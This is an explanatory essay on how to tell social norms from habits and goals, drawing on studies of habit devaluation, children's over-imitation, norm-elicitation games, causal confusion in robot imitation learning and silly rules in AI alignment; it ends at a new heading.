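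Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, found a simpler explanation. People who have eaten their fill may still want to earn food for later, or may press a key because they are bored. In a new experiment with 107 students, they used money instead of food, and devalued an outcome by making it cost participants money. Most participants then stopped working for it, however long they had trained. Those who kept going were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. In the two earlier teams' data, apparent habits were also more common where the devaluation had worked less well.

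Alternative tests have problems too. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) found that a test in which responding starts to prevent the reward instead of producing it didn't detect habits. Hurrying people can make habits easier to see by leaving less time to override them, but in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) found that the results depended on the kind of test. Researchers also disagree about whether insensitivity to value is part of what a habit is. According to Eder, Mitschke and colleagues (2025), in *Motivational control of habits*, it may instead depend on how the brain controls habits.

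An engineer could devalue the courier's detours by replacing the grass with artificial turf that nobody can damage. If the courier starts crossing it, she was probably protecting the grass. If she keeps to the path, she may have a habit, but she may also not have noticed the change, or may think the owner still minds. In either of those last two cases, an engineer who inferred a habit would discard a norm because the test had failed, just as psychologists mistook deliberate actions for habits.

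A deeper problem with using devaluation to detect norms is that people also follow rules that achieve nothing. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, asked people online to move a circle across a screen, past a red traffic light. Participants started with 20 units of money and lost one every second. The instructions stated that the rule was to wait for the green light, but nobody enforced it, and breaking it harmed no one. Even so, 70% of participants waited. When the researchers first checked that participants understood what waiting would cost, 58% still waited. A test based only on outcomes would classify these people as acting out of habit.

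Some participants may have waited out of habit, since most people are used to stopping at red lights. Gächter and colleagues therefore ran another version that replaced the traffic light with a grey area, where the rule was to wait for a cross to disappear. About 60% waited, so the familiar signal seems to have made little difference. A habit specific to traffic lights can't explain this result, though a general habit of following instructions still could.

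### Repealing the rule

A more direct test is to remove the rule itself. Suppose every resident tells the couriers that they are welcome to walk on the grass, and all the couriers hear about it and believe it. The norm then disappears at once, while the default stays the same for a while. Each of these combinations fits the courier's behaviour before the change, on both ordinary and urgent deliveries:

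| Default for the path | Norm against crossing | Path use just after the repeal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no habit) | 4.2 | 12% |
| 80% | 2.8 | 35% |
| 95% | 1.3 | 72% |
| 98.5% | 0 | 90% |

The fall in the log-odds equals the strength of the norm, so the test can measure how much of a behaviour is norm and how much is habit, as well as detect pure cases. The engineer has to measure the fall soon after the announcement, because a later fall could be a habit fading.

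The calculation assumes that the announcement removes the whole norm and changes nothing else. On Bicchieri's account, a social norm depends on what the courier expects others to do and to approve of. A notice from the residents may not change either expectation, for example if the courier thinks they are only being polite. A courier who believes that trampling gardens is wrong will also keep to the path. In both cases the test would misclassify a norm as a habit. It can also misclassify a habit as a norm if the residents lay stepping stones when they make the announcement, because crossing then becomes easier as well as permitted.

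### Other people's eyes and feet

An engineer who can't repeal a rule can look for changes in the expectations behind it. If the courier's norm depends on what other couriers do, seeing them cross the lawn should weaken it. If this halved the norm from 4.2 to 2.1, her use of the path would fall from 90% to 52%, whereas it would stay at 90% if she were acting purely from habit. In experiments by Gächter and colleagues, watching others break the rule made people moderately more likely to break it. But seeing colleagues cross may also teach the courier that the ground is firm. To rule this out, the engineer could have her watch colleagues cross a lawn she already knows is dry.

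Audiences and sanctions can be informative in a similar way. If she crosses only when nobody is looking, a habit is an unlikely explanation. But keeping to the path when she is alone doesn't show that she is acting out of habit, since the participants at the traffic light were alone and anonymous too. Gächter and colleagues found that compliance increased when breaking the rule led to penalties or had consequences for other people, but most people who complied did so without either. They attribute most of the compliance to social expectations and to people who follow rules unconditionally. When they asked a separate group to judge the task, about 90% thought that most others would consider breaking the rule inappropriate. People can evidently have such expectations even when no one will find out what they did.

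All these tests assume that a habit doesn't respond to the news. Without that assumption, a norm and a habit again can't be told apart. If the default policy can depend on whether someone is watching, a courier could have one habit for when she is alone and another for when she has company. This explanation is far-fetched when the news is an announcement made that morning, because she has had no time to form a habit around it. It is more plausible when the news is that someone is watching, since she may have spent years behaving differently in front of customers.

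### Differences between people

Habits depend on personal history, so they should vary more between people than norms do. But compliance with norms varies too. Between 30% and 45% of participants broke the traffic-light rule or its abstract equivalent. Gächter and colleagues also mention an experiment that tested people twice, a month apart, on a different rule and found that each person's tendency to follow it was stable. A stable difference between two couriers therefore doesn't show that either has a habit.

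The direction of the differences between couriers may be more informative. If there is a norm against crossing lawns, couriers who break it should mostly do so when it saves them time, whereas if they have only personal habits, some should also habitually cross lawns where the path is just as short. This test fails if their habits come from a common source, such as the same trainer.

### The last apple

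Norms can also depend on which other options a person has. The economist Amartya Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) gives the example of a dinner guest who declines the last apple in the bowl and has nothing instead, because taking it would be rude. If the bowl had contained two apples, the guest would have taken one. The guest likes apples just as much in both cases, but the second apple makes it acceptable to take one.

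No fixed reward for each item can express this. Suppose the guest takes the last apple on 10% of evenings, so the odds of taking it rather than nothing are 1 to 9. A guest who chooses by softmax with fixed rewards would have the same odds for each apple in a bowl of two, so would take an apple on only 18% of evenings. But a polite guest who likes apples would take one on most evenings. Earlier, ln π correctly predicted what people would do after losing one of their options, but that result assumes the rewards of the remaining options don't change. The prediction would fail for this guest if someone else took one of the two apples first.

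An engineer can solve the problem by including the number of apples in the state, so that taking the last apple has a different reward from taking any other. As with the rule about new turf, this requires knowing in advance which facts matter to the norm. The effect of the number of apples on a guest's choice can also help to identify a norm, because a guest who declines apples out of habit would probably decline them from a full bowl too, and one who habitually eats fruit after dinner would probably take the last apple.

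But the guest may leave the last apple for other reasons, such as suspecting that everyone else rejected it because it is bruised. The host could check by offering the guest a single fresh apple when they are dining alone. If the guest takes it, they were probably leaving the last apple for someone else.

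## How do people tell norms from goals and habits?

People rarely need slow tests, such as announcing a repeal or laying artificial turf, to recognise a norm. After watching a few other diners, someone eating in a foreign cafeteria for the first time can often tell whether she should return her tray. Psychologists and economists have studied what information people use to make such judgements, and much of it is missing from a log of states and actions.

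### A tray and a piece of litter

In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) asked 200 people in the United States to judge two short illustrated stories. In the first, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant with a tray return station and leaves the tray on the table. Casey, watching without Bailey's knowledge, can ask Bailey to return the tray or say nothing. In the second, Avery drops some crumpled paper in the street and Darcy sees it. Participants rated how likely it was that each character wanted a certain outcome, and how likely it was that a norm existed.

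Tan and Ong's hypothesis is that people think of a desire as belonging to one person and a norm as applying to everyone in the situation. They compared three models of how people might think norms, desires and actions fit together, along with two cut-down versions. For each story, they split the participants into five groups. Four groups supplied the ingredients, such as how likely Bailey would be to return the tray if there was a norm but Bailey didn't want to. From these averages, each model used Bayes' rule to calculate what an observer should believe after seeing the characters act. The fifth group, of about 50 people, gave their own beliefs. The last two columns show how closely each model's answers correlated with theirs:

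| Model | How a norm affects people | Tray | Litter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | It changes what they want and also affects their actions directly | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | It affects their actions directly but not what they want | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | It affects their actions only by changing what they want | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | The model has no norm | 0.944 | 0.772 |
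| Norm only | The model has no desires | 0.384 | 0.461 |

The tray results don't single out one model, and the version without a norm did as well as the fully connected one. The litter results and the ingredients both favour the fully connected model. Participants thought a norm would make Bailey more likely to want to return the tray, which contradicts the joint-effect model. They also thought it would make Bailey more likely to return it even if Bailey's wants stayed the same, which contradicts desire mediation. Tan and Ong suggest that litter separates the models better because a prohibition tends to go against what people want. Each correlation compares only a small set of group averages, so even values above 0.9 are weaker evidence than they seem.

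In both stories, belief in the norm fell when participants saw someone break it and rose again when the onlooker objected. We can see why with the courier. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance of a norm against crossing lawns. A courier who cares only about time crosses on 88% of deliveries, and one who also follows the norm crosses on 10%. After seeing one crossing, the observer should lower the probability of a norm to 10%. Then a neighbour tells the courier to use the path. If neighbours do this after 30% of crossings where there is a norm and 1% where there isn't, the probability rises to 77%.

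A reproach is useful evidence of a norm because the courier's habits can't explain it. If one courier always turns left at the gate, that gives nobody a reason to complain when another turns right. The neighbour's wishes could explain a reproach, though, and Tan and Ong's models allow for this by giving the onlooker desires too. A lawn's owner who objects may only want to protect her grass, so an objection from a passer-by with nothing at stake should count for more.

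The experiment provides less evidence about how people discover a norm they don't know. Many participants were already sure that the norms existed before they saw anyone act, and Tan and Ong recommend repeating the test in a less familiar setting. The questions also named the norm, so participants didn't have to think of it themselves. None of the models includes habit, so if Bailey had returned the tray out of habit, the models could only have attributed this to a desire or a norm.

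### A lamp and a forehead

Young children know fewer norms, so experiments with them come closer to the problem of discovering norms. In a 2002 experiment, 14-month-old infants watched an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this while holding a blanket around herself with both hands, and the others saw her do it with her hands free. A week later, 69% of the infants who had seen her with free hands used their own foreheads, compared with 21% of those who had seen her holding the blanket.

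The researchers concluded that infants copy an odd action only if the situation doesn't explain it, which psychologists call *rational imitation*. If an adult turns on a lamp with her forehead because her hands are holding a blanket, the infant has no other reason to look for. If her hands are free, she may have a reason that the infant can't see. An engineer does something similar when subtracting the task reward to find which behaviour it leaves unexplained.

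Researchers in Leipzig repeated the experiment and found a simpler explanation. A distraction during the demonstration had probably caused the difference, according to the Max Planck Society's *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking*. An infant who was looking at something else when the adult bent forward could not have copied the odd movement. This experiment therefore doesn't seem to be good evidence that one-year-olds can separate a demonstrator's goals from her constraints.

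### Copying steps that do nothing

Older children often copy steps that visibly achieve nothing, which is called *over-imitation*. *'Over-imitation'*, a review of 54 studies by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, traces the research to a 2005 experiment with young chimpanzees and children aged three and four. An adult poked a stick into the top of a box, where it only hit a barrier, and then used the stick to get a reward out through the front.

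Both species poked the top of the box when it was opaque, but the chimpanzees mostly stopped when it was transparent. Among chimpanzees that started with the opaque box, the median share of pokes that went into the useless hole fell from 59% to 6%. Among children who saw the boxes in the same order, the median share was 71% with the opaque box and 80% with the transparent one. The adult had left the room and had told the children to do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward.

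A child might copy the useless poke because she thinks it helps to release the reward, because she thinks people ought to open the box that way, or because she wants to be like the adult. If she thinks the poke helps, she has misunderstood the task, like an observer who wrongly thinks the courier is avoiding soft ground. If she thinks everyone ought to poke the box, she has inferred a norm, as an observer might from the courier's detours. A log of her actions would look the same in both cases.

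In *The hidden structure of overimitation*, Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) argue for the first explanation. They first praised children aged three to five for spotting "silly" steps, such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid. The children then copied equally pointless steps on unfamiliar puzzle objects, and those who had done best in training copied as often as the rest. Warning the children not to do anything "silly and extra" made no detectable difference. In another test, the experimenter told the children that the study was over and asked them to check, as a favour, whether the toys were back inside the objects. On two of the three objects, the children performed the useless steps about as often as before.

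Children stopped copying the useless action only when it was done to a separate object that didn't touch the one containing the toy. They then performed it no more often than children who had seen no demonstration. Lyons and colleagues conclude that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions as causes, except where this would mean that one object moved another without touching it. A child following a norm would have had no reason to care whether the objects touched.

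### Protest over a skipped step

Children's reactions to others are better evidence of what the children believe. Kenward (2012) found that preschoolers object when a puppet leaves out a useless step (*Over-imitating preschoolers believe unnecessary actions are normative and enforce their performance*). Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) used such objections to test competing explanations of overimitation (*Why do children overimitate?*).

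Ninety-five children aged three and five were shown three games. In one, the experimenter turned the hand of a clock on a separate box, then lifted some barriers so that a marble rolled down a slope and rang a bell. After the child had taken a turn, a puppet played twice, once turning the clock hand and once leaving that step out.

A child who thinks the clock helps to ring the bell might object when the puppet skips it. But once the bell rings anyway, she has learned that the clock isn't needed and has no reason to complain. A child who only wants to be like the experimenter has no reason to care what the puppet does. But a child who thinks the clock is part of the game, as using your feet is part of football, should still object after the bell has rung.

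Children objected in 29% of the games where the puppet skipped the useless step, and about half of the children objected at least once. They hardly ever objected when the puppet included the step. Most of the clear objections included words such as "must", and some came after the puppet had already succeeded. Five-year-olds also said more often than chance that skipping the step was wrong and including it was right, while three-year-olds did not.

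The experimenter's words also affected how children reacted. With some children, she first showed how the bell worked and then said she was going to "dax". With others, she said only that she was going to ring the bells. The sequence with the clock was the same, but children who had heard the made-up name objected more often when the puppet left out the step. A name suggests that there is a right way to do something, and a log of the experimenter's movements would not include the name.

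The 29% figure partly depends on the set-up, because the puppet had made mistakes in a warm-up game to encourage the children to correct it. The warm-up doesn't explain why they corrected the puppet only for leaving out the useless step. Copying the step also became somewhat less common after the puppet succeeded without it, so a few children may have believed until then that the step helped.

Some children objected even when the experimenter had talked only about ringing the bells. Keupp and colleagues suggest that these children may have seen a norm where there wasn't one, and call this "promiscuous normativity". If the experimenter had fiddled with the clock only out of habit, these children would have mistaken her habit for a norm that applied to everyone.

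### Which explanation fits better?

Hoehl and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations covers all the findings. Children copy less when they have already learned an efficient method, and when they are alone they often leave out steps that couldn't physically affect the reward. Both findings suggest that children's beliefs about causes affect what they copy. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* adds that many of the experiments with high rates of copying used the same tool for the useful and the useless steps, which may make the useless steps seem to have an effect.

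But confusion can't be the whole explanation. In one experiment in the review, children watched one adult open a container with useless steps and another open it without them. The children copied the useless steps if the first adult stayed in the room and left them out if the second stayed. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014) used simple, familiar objects, and 62% of the children still copied a useless step at least once. When asked later, children who had copied a step rated it as sillier than those who hadn't.

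Over-imitation also generally increases with age, from almost none at 23 months to very high rates in adults. Confusion doesn't easily explain this, since adults understand boxes better than toddlers do, but the increase doesn't prove that adults are following a norm either. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten and colleagues (2016) found high rates among children and adults who watched a stranger and didn't know they were in an experiment. They argue that social theories don't readily explain this, and that people may copy everything first and drop the useless parts later.

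At least one prediction of the normative explanation has failed. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* tested whether children aged three to six would copy a useless step more often after watching two people perform it together than after watching one person, because joint performance should make the step look more like a convention. The children copied it equally often in both cases.

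Children probably copy for several reasons, and the situation determines which one matters most. Lyons and colleagues left the children alone and discouraged silly actions, whereas Keupp and colleagues stayed in the room and sometimes gave the activity a name. *A dual-process perspective on over-imitation* also proposes a framework for when each explanation applies. Copying is therefore weak evidence that a child has inferred a norm, and an objection to a puppet that has just succeeded at the task is much stronger evidence.

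### Paying people to identify the norm

Economists can set the task reward by paying people. In the *dictator game*, one player receives $10 and can give any part of it to a second player, who has no say. The experimenter knows what each choice is worth in money. If the first player gives some away, something other than money must explain it, but the motive could be a norm of fairness or just kindness.

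In dictator games, the most common choice is not the one people approve of. *Experiments on norm focusing and losses in dictator games* cites a meta-study of 20,813 offers, in which the most frequent gift was nothing and the second most frequent was half. The paper treats the equal split as the social norm because other participants approve of it. A learner that took the most common behaviour as the norm would conclude that players ought to keep everything.

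Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber (2013) developed a way to measure the norm separately. *On the robustness of social norm elicitation* repeats their procedure. Participants read about a player with $10 and rate each of the 11 possible gifts, from $0 to $10, on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They earn money if their answer to a randomly chosen question matches the most common answer in the session.

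The payment gives participants a reason to report what they think others will say instead of their personal opinion. Someone who privately sees nothing wrong with keeping the $10 will do better by answering "very inappropriate" if she expects most people to choose that. The ratings therefore come close to measuring Bicchieri's normative expectations.

The original norm-elicitation instructions are not entirely clear about whose view participants should report. *On the robustness of social norm elicitation* points out that participants are asked what they themselves believe is appropriate but are paid for matching others' answers. *A computational account of multiple motives guiding context-dependent prosocial behavior* uses a clearer version, in which participants are asked what the majority would consider appropriate.

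Krupka and Weber then combine the ratings with the money:

utility of a choice = value of the money kept + γ × appropriateness of the choice

The number γ measures how much a person cares about doing what is appropriate. This is the additive model, except that the experimenter has measured the norm instead of inferring it from what is left over.

Once both parts are measured, we can use a person's choices to estimate how much weight she gives to each. Suppose appropriateness runs from −1 to 1, and the average ratings are −0.8 for giving nothing, −0.3 for giving $2 and 0.9 for giving $5. Over many rounds, a player gives $5 three times as often as nothing, and $2 about 0.9 times as often as nothing. If she is a softmax player who values every dollar equally, only one pair of weights fits these choices: each dollar is worth about 0.8, and γ is about 3. Ratings could solve the courier's task-weight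 problem in the same way if she had at least three routes to choose from. The method fails if the ratings rise by the same amount with every extra dollar given, because money and appropriateness then always change in the same proportion.

The result also holds only if nothing else affects the choice. Kindness also makes people give more, and people approve of giving, so the estimate of γ may include some kindness. *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* describes experiments in which players gave less when they could hide their choice, and often took money from the other player when the rules allowed it. One would not expect either result if people gave purely out of kindness. The second result makes sense if a new option changes which choices seem decent, much as a second apple in the bowl changes whether taking one is rude.

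Ratings can also show why two people behave differently. A player who keeps everything may not care about the norm or may believe there isn't one, and an engineer with only a log of the player's choices would have to guess which. *How conformity can lead to polarised social behaviour* uses the paid ratings to check whether prosocial and antisocial participants have different beliefs about what is appropriate.

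The method can also be used outside games about money. The protocol for the *MECHANISMS Study* uses it to measure smoking norms among teenagers in Northern Ireland and Colombia before and after a prevention programme. The researchers also measure norms about giving money, which the programme should leave unchanged. If those ratings shifted too, the cause would probably be something other than a change in smoking norms.

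### The price of following a rule

Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov measure how much a person cares about rules in general. Their task is much like the traffic-light experiment by Gächter and colleagues, except that participants steer a figure past several red lights. Waiting costs money, so how long someone waits shows how much they will pay to follow a rule.

Waiting helps nobody, so kindness can't explain it. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov found that people who waited longer also tended to give more in the dictator game, which suggests that at least some of the giving comes from following norms. But both tasks might instead measure a wish to please the experimenter. Both were also done in a laboratory, so it isn't clear how well either predicts what someone would do around a resident's lawn.

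### What the courier's log is missing

An engineer could collect the same kinds of evidence about the courier by logging where people go and what they say, such as a neighbour's complaint or a manager's instruction to keep off the grass. Complaints are most useful for norms that people sometimes break. If every courier keeps to the path, nobody will complain, so the engineer has to look for a stated rule or ask.

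The engineer could ask the courier why she goes round. She might mention soft ground, the residents or a dog that died years ago, and each answer would suggest a different source for the detour. But people can't always explain what they do. Hoehl and colleagues describe a study in which five-year-olds could say what a useful step was for, but often didn't know why they would perform a useless one. An adult who follows a norm automatically might also be unable to explain it, so the detour isn't necessarily a habit if the courier doesn't know why she takes it.

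Paid ratings avoid this problem because they don't depend on the courier understanding her own behaviour. The engineer could show residents and couriers a clip of someone crossing the lawn and pay them for agreeing on how appropriate it is. Raters would probably find nothing wrong with crossing the empty spot in the restaurant where the waiters still walk around a missing table, even if no waiter ever crossed it. The engineer still needs the log to learn how much time a courier should give up to stay off the grass. Ratings wouldn't show this, since people often approve of an equal split and then keep the $10.

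## When do agents copy habits as if they were norms?

An engineer who trains a robot only on the courier's log has no complaints or ratings to check the courier's habits against. The robot can pick up a habit by cloning the courier's actions, by learning a reward from people who all share the habit, or by learning a reward with a network flexible enough to store her personal style. Cloning is the most direct way because it copies every regularity in the record, but it can also give the robot habits the courier never had.

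### A light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard blacked out. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second can drive. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, but the light comes on only after braking starts. *Causal confusion* is the error of treating something that accompanies the expert's action as its cause.

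They tested the idea on five simulated tasks, including a one-legged hopping robot and the video game Pong. In one version, the input included the demonstrator's previous action, for example as a small number in the corner of the screen. Policies trained on this version needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or never did, even though the extra information should have made the tasks easier. In Pong, the policy with the extra number predicted new demonstrations better but played worse.

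The paper also reproduces results from another team's realistic driving simulator. A policy that received the car's recent path predicted the recordings better than one that didn't, but it drove only about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) traces many such failures to the shortcut of repeating the previous action. Suppose a recording has 60 decisions, and the driver waits at a red light for the first 30 and drives for the last 30. A policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong once, when the light changes, so it is about 98% accurate on the recording, but on the road it would never set off from the light.

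To see how common this is, they cloned experts on six simulated robots, giving each clone the current observation and the one before. They measured how well a small network could predict each action from the previous nine. The clones were more predictable than the experts on all six robots, and the prediction error for the humanoid clone was about 38 times smaller than for its expert. Clones tended to perform worse the more predictable they were relative to their experts, and some simulated cheetahs never started to run. The experts had no habit of standing still, so in this case the training method created it.

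### Do newer policies still do this?

The evidence on repeated actions is now more mixed. Many recent robots use *diffusion policies*, which generate a sequence of actions by gradually removing random noise. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, repeated the predictability test. Successive actions were still too strongly linked in older policies that output a single best guess, but in diffusion policies the link was 10 to 100 times weaker than in the demonstrations. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, trained nearly 200 policies and found that, given enough data and a suitable network, long histories did much less harm than earlier work had suggested. They add that nobody has yet rigorously studied how much causal confusion affects diffusion policies.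 Repeating the last action therefore looks like a problem that better design can reduce.

Other shortcuts remain common. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) describes a robot whose performance dropped drastically when the researchers removed six irrelevant cubes from the scene. According to *Escaping the instruction blackhole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (2026), large robot policies often ignore their instructions, partly because what the robot is already doing makes the instruction redundant.

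Driving policies also still rely on the car's current speed. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave a planner called VAD a false speed of zero while the car was moving. The average error in its planned position rose from 0.61 to 5.54 metres. In a simulator where the plan steers the car, the share of successful drives fell from 16.9% to 3.5%. Some reliance on speed is reasonable, because speed affects where a car will be in three seconds. But the planner also received two seconds of camera images, from which it could have inferred that the car was moving. A redesign that plans separately from the scene and from the car's motion, then combines the two plans, helped only partly, with an error of 4.08 metres and a success rate of 5.8% at the same false speed.

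In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited a driving planner by deleting detected objects one at a time and measuring how far the plan moved. On average, vehicles and people that could physically affect the car had 9.5 times as much influence on the plan as those that couldn't. In some frames, though, an irrelevant object moved the plan as much as a real cause did. Suppressing the irrelevant objects changed the standard error measures by less than 0.1 metres, so an engineer who checks only those measures would not notice the problem.

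### Quirks that everyone in the data shares

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, show that a robot can carry out the wrong instruction when its demonstrations vary too little. They fine-tuned π0, a large general-purpose robot policy, on two sets of recordings, each with its own camera position and its own instruction. When they gave the robot the second set's instruction but used the first set's camera position, it carried out the first set's instruction.

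They also calculate how strongly two such sets link an irrelevant factor to a relevant one, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the sets have no camera position or instruction in common, the strength of the link is:

4 ÷ (variety + 4)

Variety is the total entropy, in bits, of the camera positions and instructions within each set. With one position and one instruction per set, the variety is zero and the link is 1, so the instruction can be predicted perfectly from the camera position. With four of each per set, and every combination within a set equally common, the variety is 8 and the link is 0.33.

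π0 is a cloned policy, but a residual reward would have the same weakness if, for example, every courier in the records had learned the same detour at the same depot. Guo and colleagues make the general point that when a coincidence holds in every environment, no statistic from the training data can distinguish it from a cause. The orchard newcomer, only about a third of whose accepted rules were real norms, made a similar mistake about a river that never got very dirty.

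Equipment can also cause quirks in a demonstration. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, imagine someone using a joystick to show a robot arm how to carry coffee. The controls are so awkward that even the person's best attempt spills 75% of the coffee. If the robot assumes the person could have made any movement, including one that spills nothing, it will conclude that they like spilling coffee. The paper proves that, with a perfectly rational teacher, a robot that overestimates what the teacher could have done may become certain of the wrong reward, while one that underestimates it will at worst learn nothing. The robot should therefore compare each demonstration only with simpler or clumsier versions of it. Spilling 75% then looks like an attempt to keep the cup upright, and a user study suggests that this method brings the robot closer to learning what people meant.

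### Rewards that store a style

A learned reward can also include one person's habit. In adversarial IRL, the discriminator rewards whatever distinguishes the demonstrator from the agent. Suppose the courier checks her phone at the gate on 80% of deliveries, and an untrained agent stops there on 5%. The initial score for stopping is ln(80 ÷ 5) = 2.8, which is higher than the 2.0 for taking the path in the earlier example. A reward that can depend only on walking time and lawns cannot represent the phone check, but a large network that receives the full state can.

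Adversarial training doesn't reliably prevent causal confusion either. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) found that GAIL, the adversarial method that produces only a policy, failed when the input revealed the previous action. de Haan and colleagues found that GAIL overcame the same problem on the hopping robot, but only after about 1,500 practice runs, and that it did no better than chance on the video games.

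Language models provide a clearer case of rewards that favour style. Developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to earn a high reward. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, explain that such reward models can favour long or flattering answers whatever their quality. Their method divides the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts. It predicts the reward from one part and trains the other to contain nothing that helps predict the reward. This made the reward model more accurate and less sensitive to length and flattery.

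The division still depends on people's choices. If raters habitually pick the longer answer, length does cause their choices, and nothing in the method would remove it. A habit and a reward predict the same choices here, as they did for the courier. Collecting more choices may not help. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a study of three robot tasks in which the learned rewards still showed causal confusion after large numbers of comparisons.

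### Habits in robot datasets

In *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024), 40 people without special training each guided a robot to put toppings on ice cream. Fourteen shook the jar slightly to test the robot's grip, and 17 poured out a few toppings first to check the aim. Both actions make sense for someone who can't feel the forces on the gripper. A robot with a force sensor would gain nothing from shaking the jar, but it might learn to do so anyway, because 34 of the 40 demonstrations succeeded and success alone wouldn't show which steps were unnecessary.

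Professional operators have habits too. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a dataset of over a million recordings, in which people often moved the robot along similar paths at different speeds. The researchers trained a network to predict the usual speed from the camera images, then slowed down or sped up each segment of movement to match. They kept the differences in path, because going left or right around an object can be a real choice of strategy. Average scores on four tasks, such as folding shorts and pouring water, rose from 0.46 to 0.53, as large a gain as using 2.5 times as much data for the initial training.

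Operators sometimes differ in speed for reasons other than style, and Shi and colleagues say their method doesn't suit tasks such as table tennis. The same concern applies to norms. If all operators slow down near a person, the network will predict a slow speed there and the method will preserve it, but if only the considerate operators slow down, averaging will weaken the slowdown.

### Why a group might want pointless rules

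Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, argue that it can be right to copy behaviour that serves no purpose, which has so far counted as a mistake. Their example is arrow-making among the Awá, a group of hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men use only dark feathers and smoke every part of the arrow, including the feathers. On nine trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine. A robot that learned to make arrows by IRL might leave out the smoking because it seems to do nothing for the feathers. But the villagers evidently treat these practices as rules, since they mock the one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers, and he doesn't socialise with them.

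Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule *silly* if nobody else directly gains or loses anything material when a person follows it. The group may still care about it deeply. To explain why groups have such rules, they use a model in which two random members of a group repeatedly meet an outsider:

1. One member is the possible victim of a violation and the other is a bystander.
2. Some members are punishers, who pay a small cost at each meeting to show that they would punish a violation.
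3. The outsider follows the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise.
4. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider follows it and loses 1 when the outsider breaks it. If the rule is silly, the victim gains and loses nothing.

Members can leave permanently, after which their payoff is zero. If signalling didn't reduce payoffs, staying would be worthwhile only if more than half of the group were punishers. Nobody knows the share of punishers, so members estimate it from the meetings they take part in. Silly rules add meetings without replacing any important ones, so members get more chances to learn at little risk.

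Suppose a member estimates that 60% of the group are punishers, with only as much confidence as two observations would give. Meeting one non-punisher lowers the estimate to 40%, and the member may leave a group worth staying in. If the member instead has ten meetings in the same time, nine of them about silly rules, and six of the ten bystanders are punishers, the estimate stays at 60%.

In the simulations, each group had 100 members. When 60% were punishers but members had become unsure of this, and signalling reduced their payoffs only slightly, about 75% of the groups in which 90% of rules were silly survived for 250 time steps, keeping about half their members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members, even when they survived. When only 40% were punishers, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members. But when members already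 had a good idea of the share of punishers, silly rules only reduced payoffs, and when the reduction was larger, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the argument to agents that learn by trial and error, and finds that silly rules help them learn to enforce and follow rules.

The argument doesn't justify copying habits. Silly rules are useful in the model because people enforce them, and nobody enforces a habit such as taking a detour around a garden whose dog died years ago. The argument also supports enforcing silly rules more directly than following them. If a robot follows every silly rule no matter who is watching, people can't learn from its behaviour whether the bystanders would punish a violation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask what would happen if many robots ignored or enforced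 silly rules, but leave these questions open.

### When should a robot follow a rule with no visible purpose?

A robot therefore needs evidence that people expect others to follow the rule, such as the mockery in the Awá village. How much evidence it needs depends on how burdensome the rule is to follow. Suppose breaking a real norm is as bad as the courier's penalty of 4.2 suggests. A detour with a burden of 2 on the same scale is then worth making if the chance that the norm exists is above 48%. If the supposed rule were that the robot must touch the gatepost, which takes a second, a chance of 0.4% would be enough. With urgent medicines, the detour's burden is 6, so the robot should cross the lawn even if it is certain the norm exists.

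This calculation leaves out the risk that a robot touching every gatepost just in case will start a new rule, as the learners in the orchard did.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn of two further mistakes. A robot that doesn't distinguish silly rules from important ones may expect dress codes to vary as little from place to place as speeding rules do. It may also treat every enforced rule as equally important, which works until it can't follow them all. It should then give up the silly rules first. But it can't identify those from the strength of enforcement alone, so it also needs to know who would be harmed if a rule were broken.

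Like *NormGym*, *Reading the Room* (2026) tests whether language models can learn arbitrary norms from a community's reactions. It uses 48 silly norms, such as writing more than 400 words.

### What removes a copied habit?

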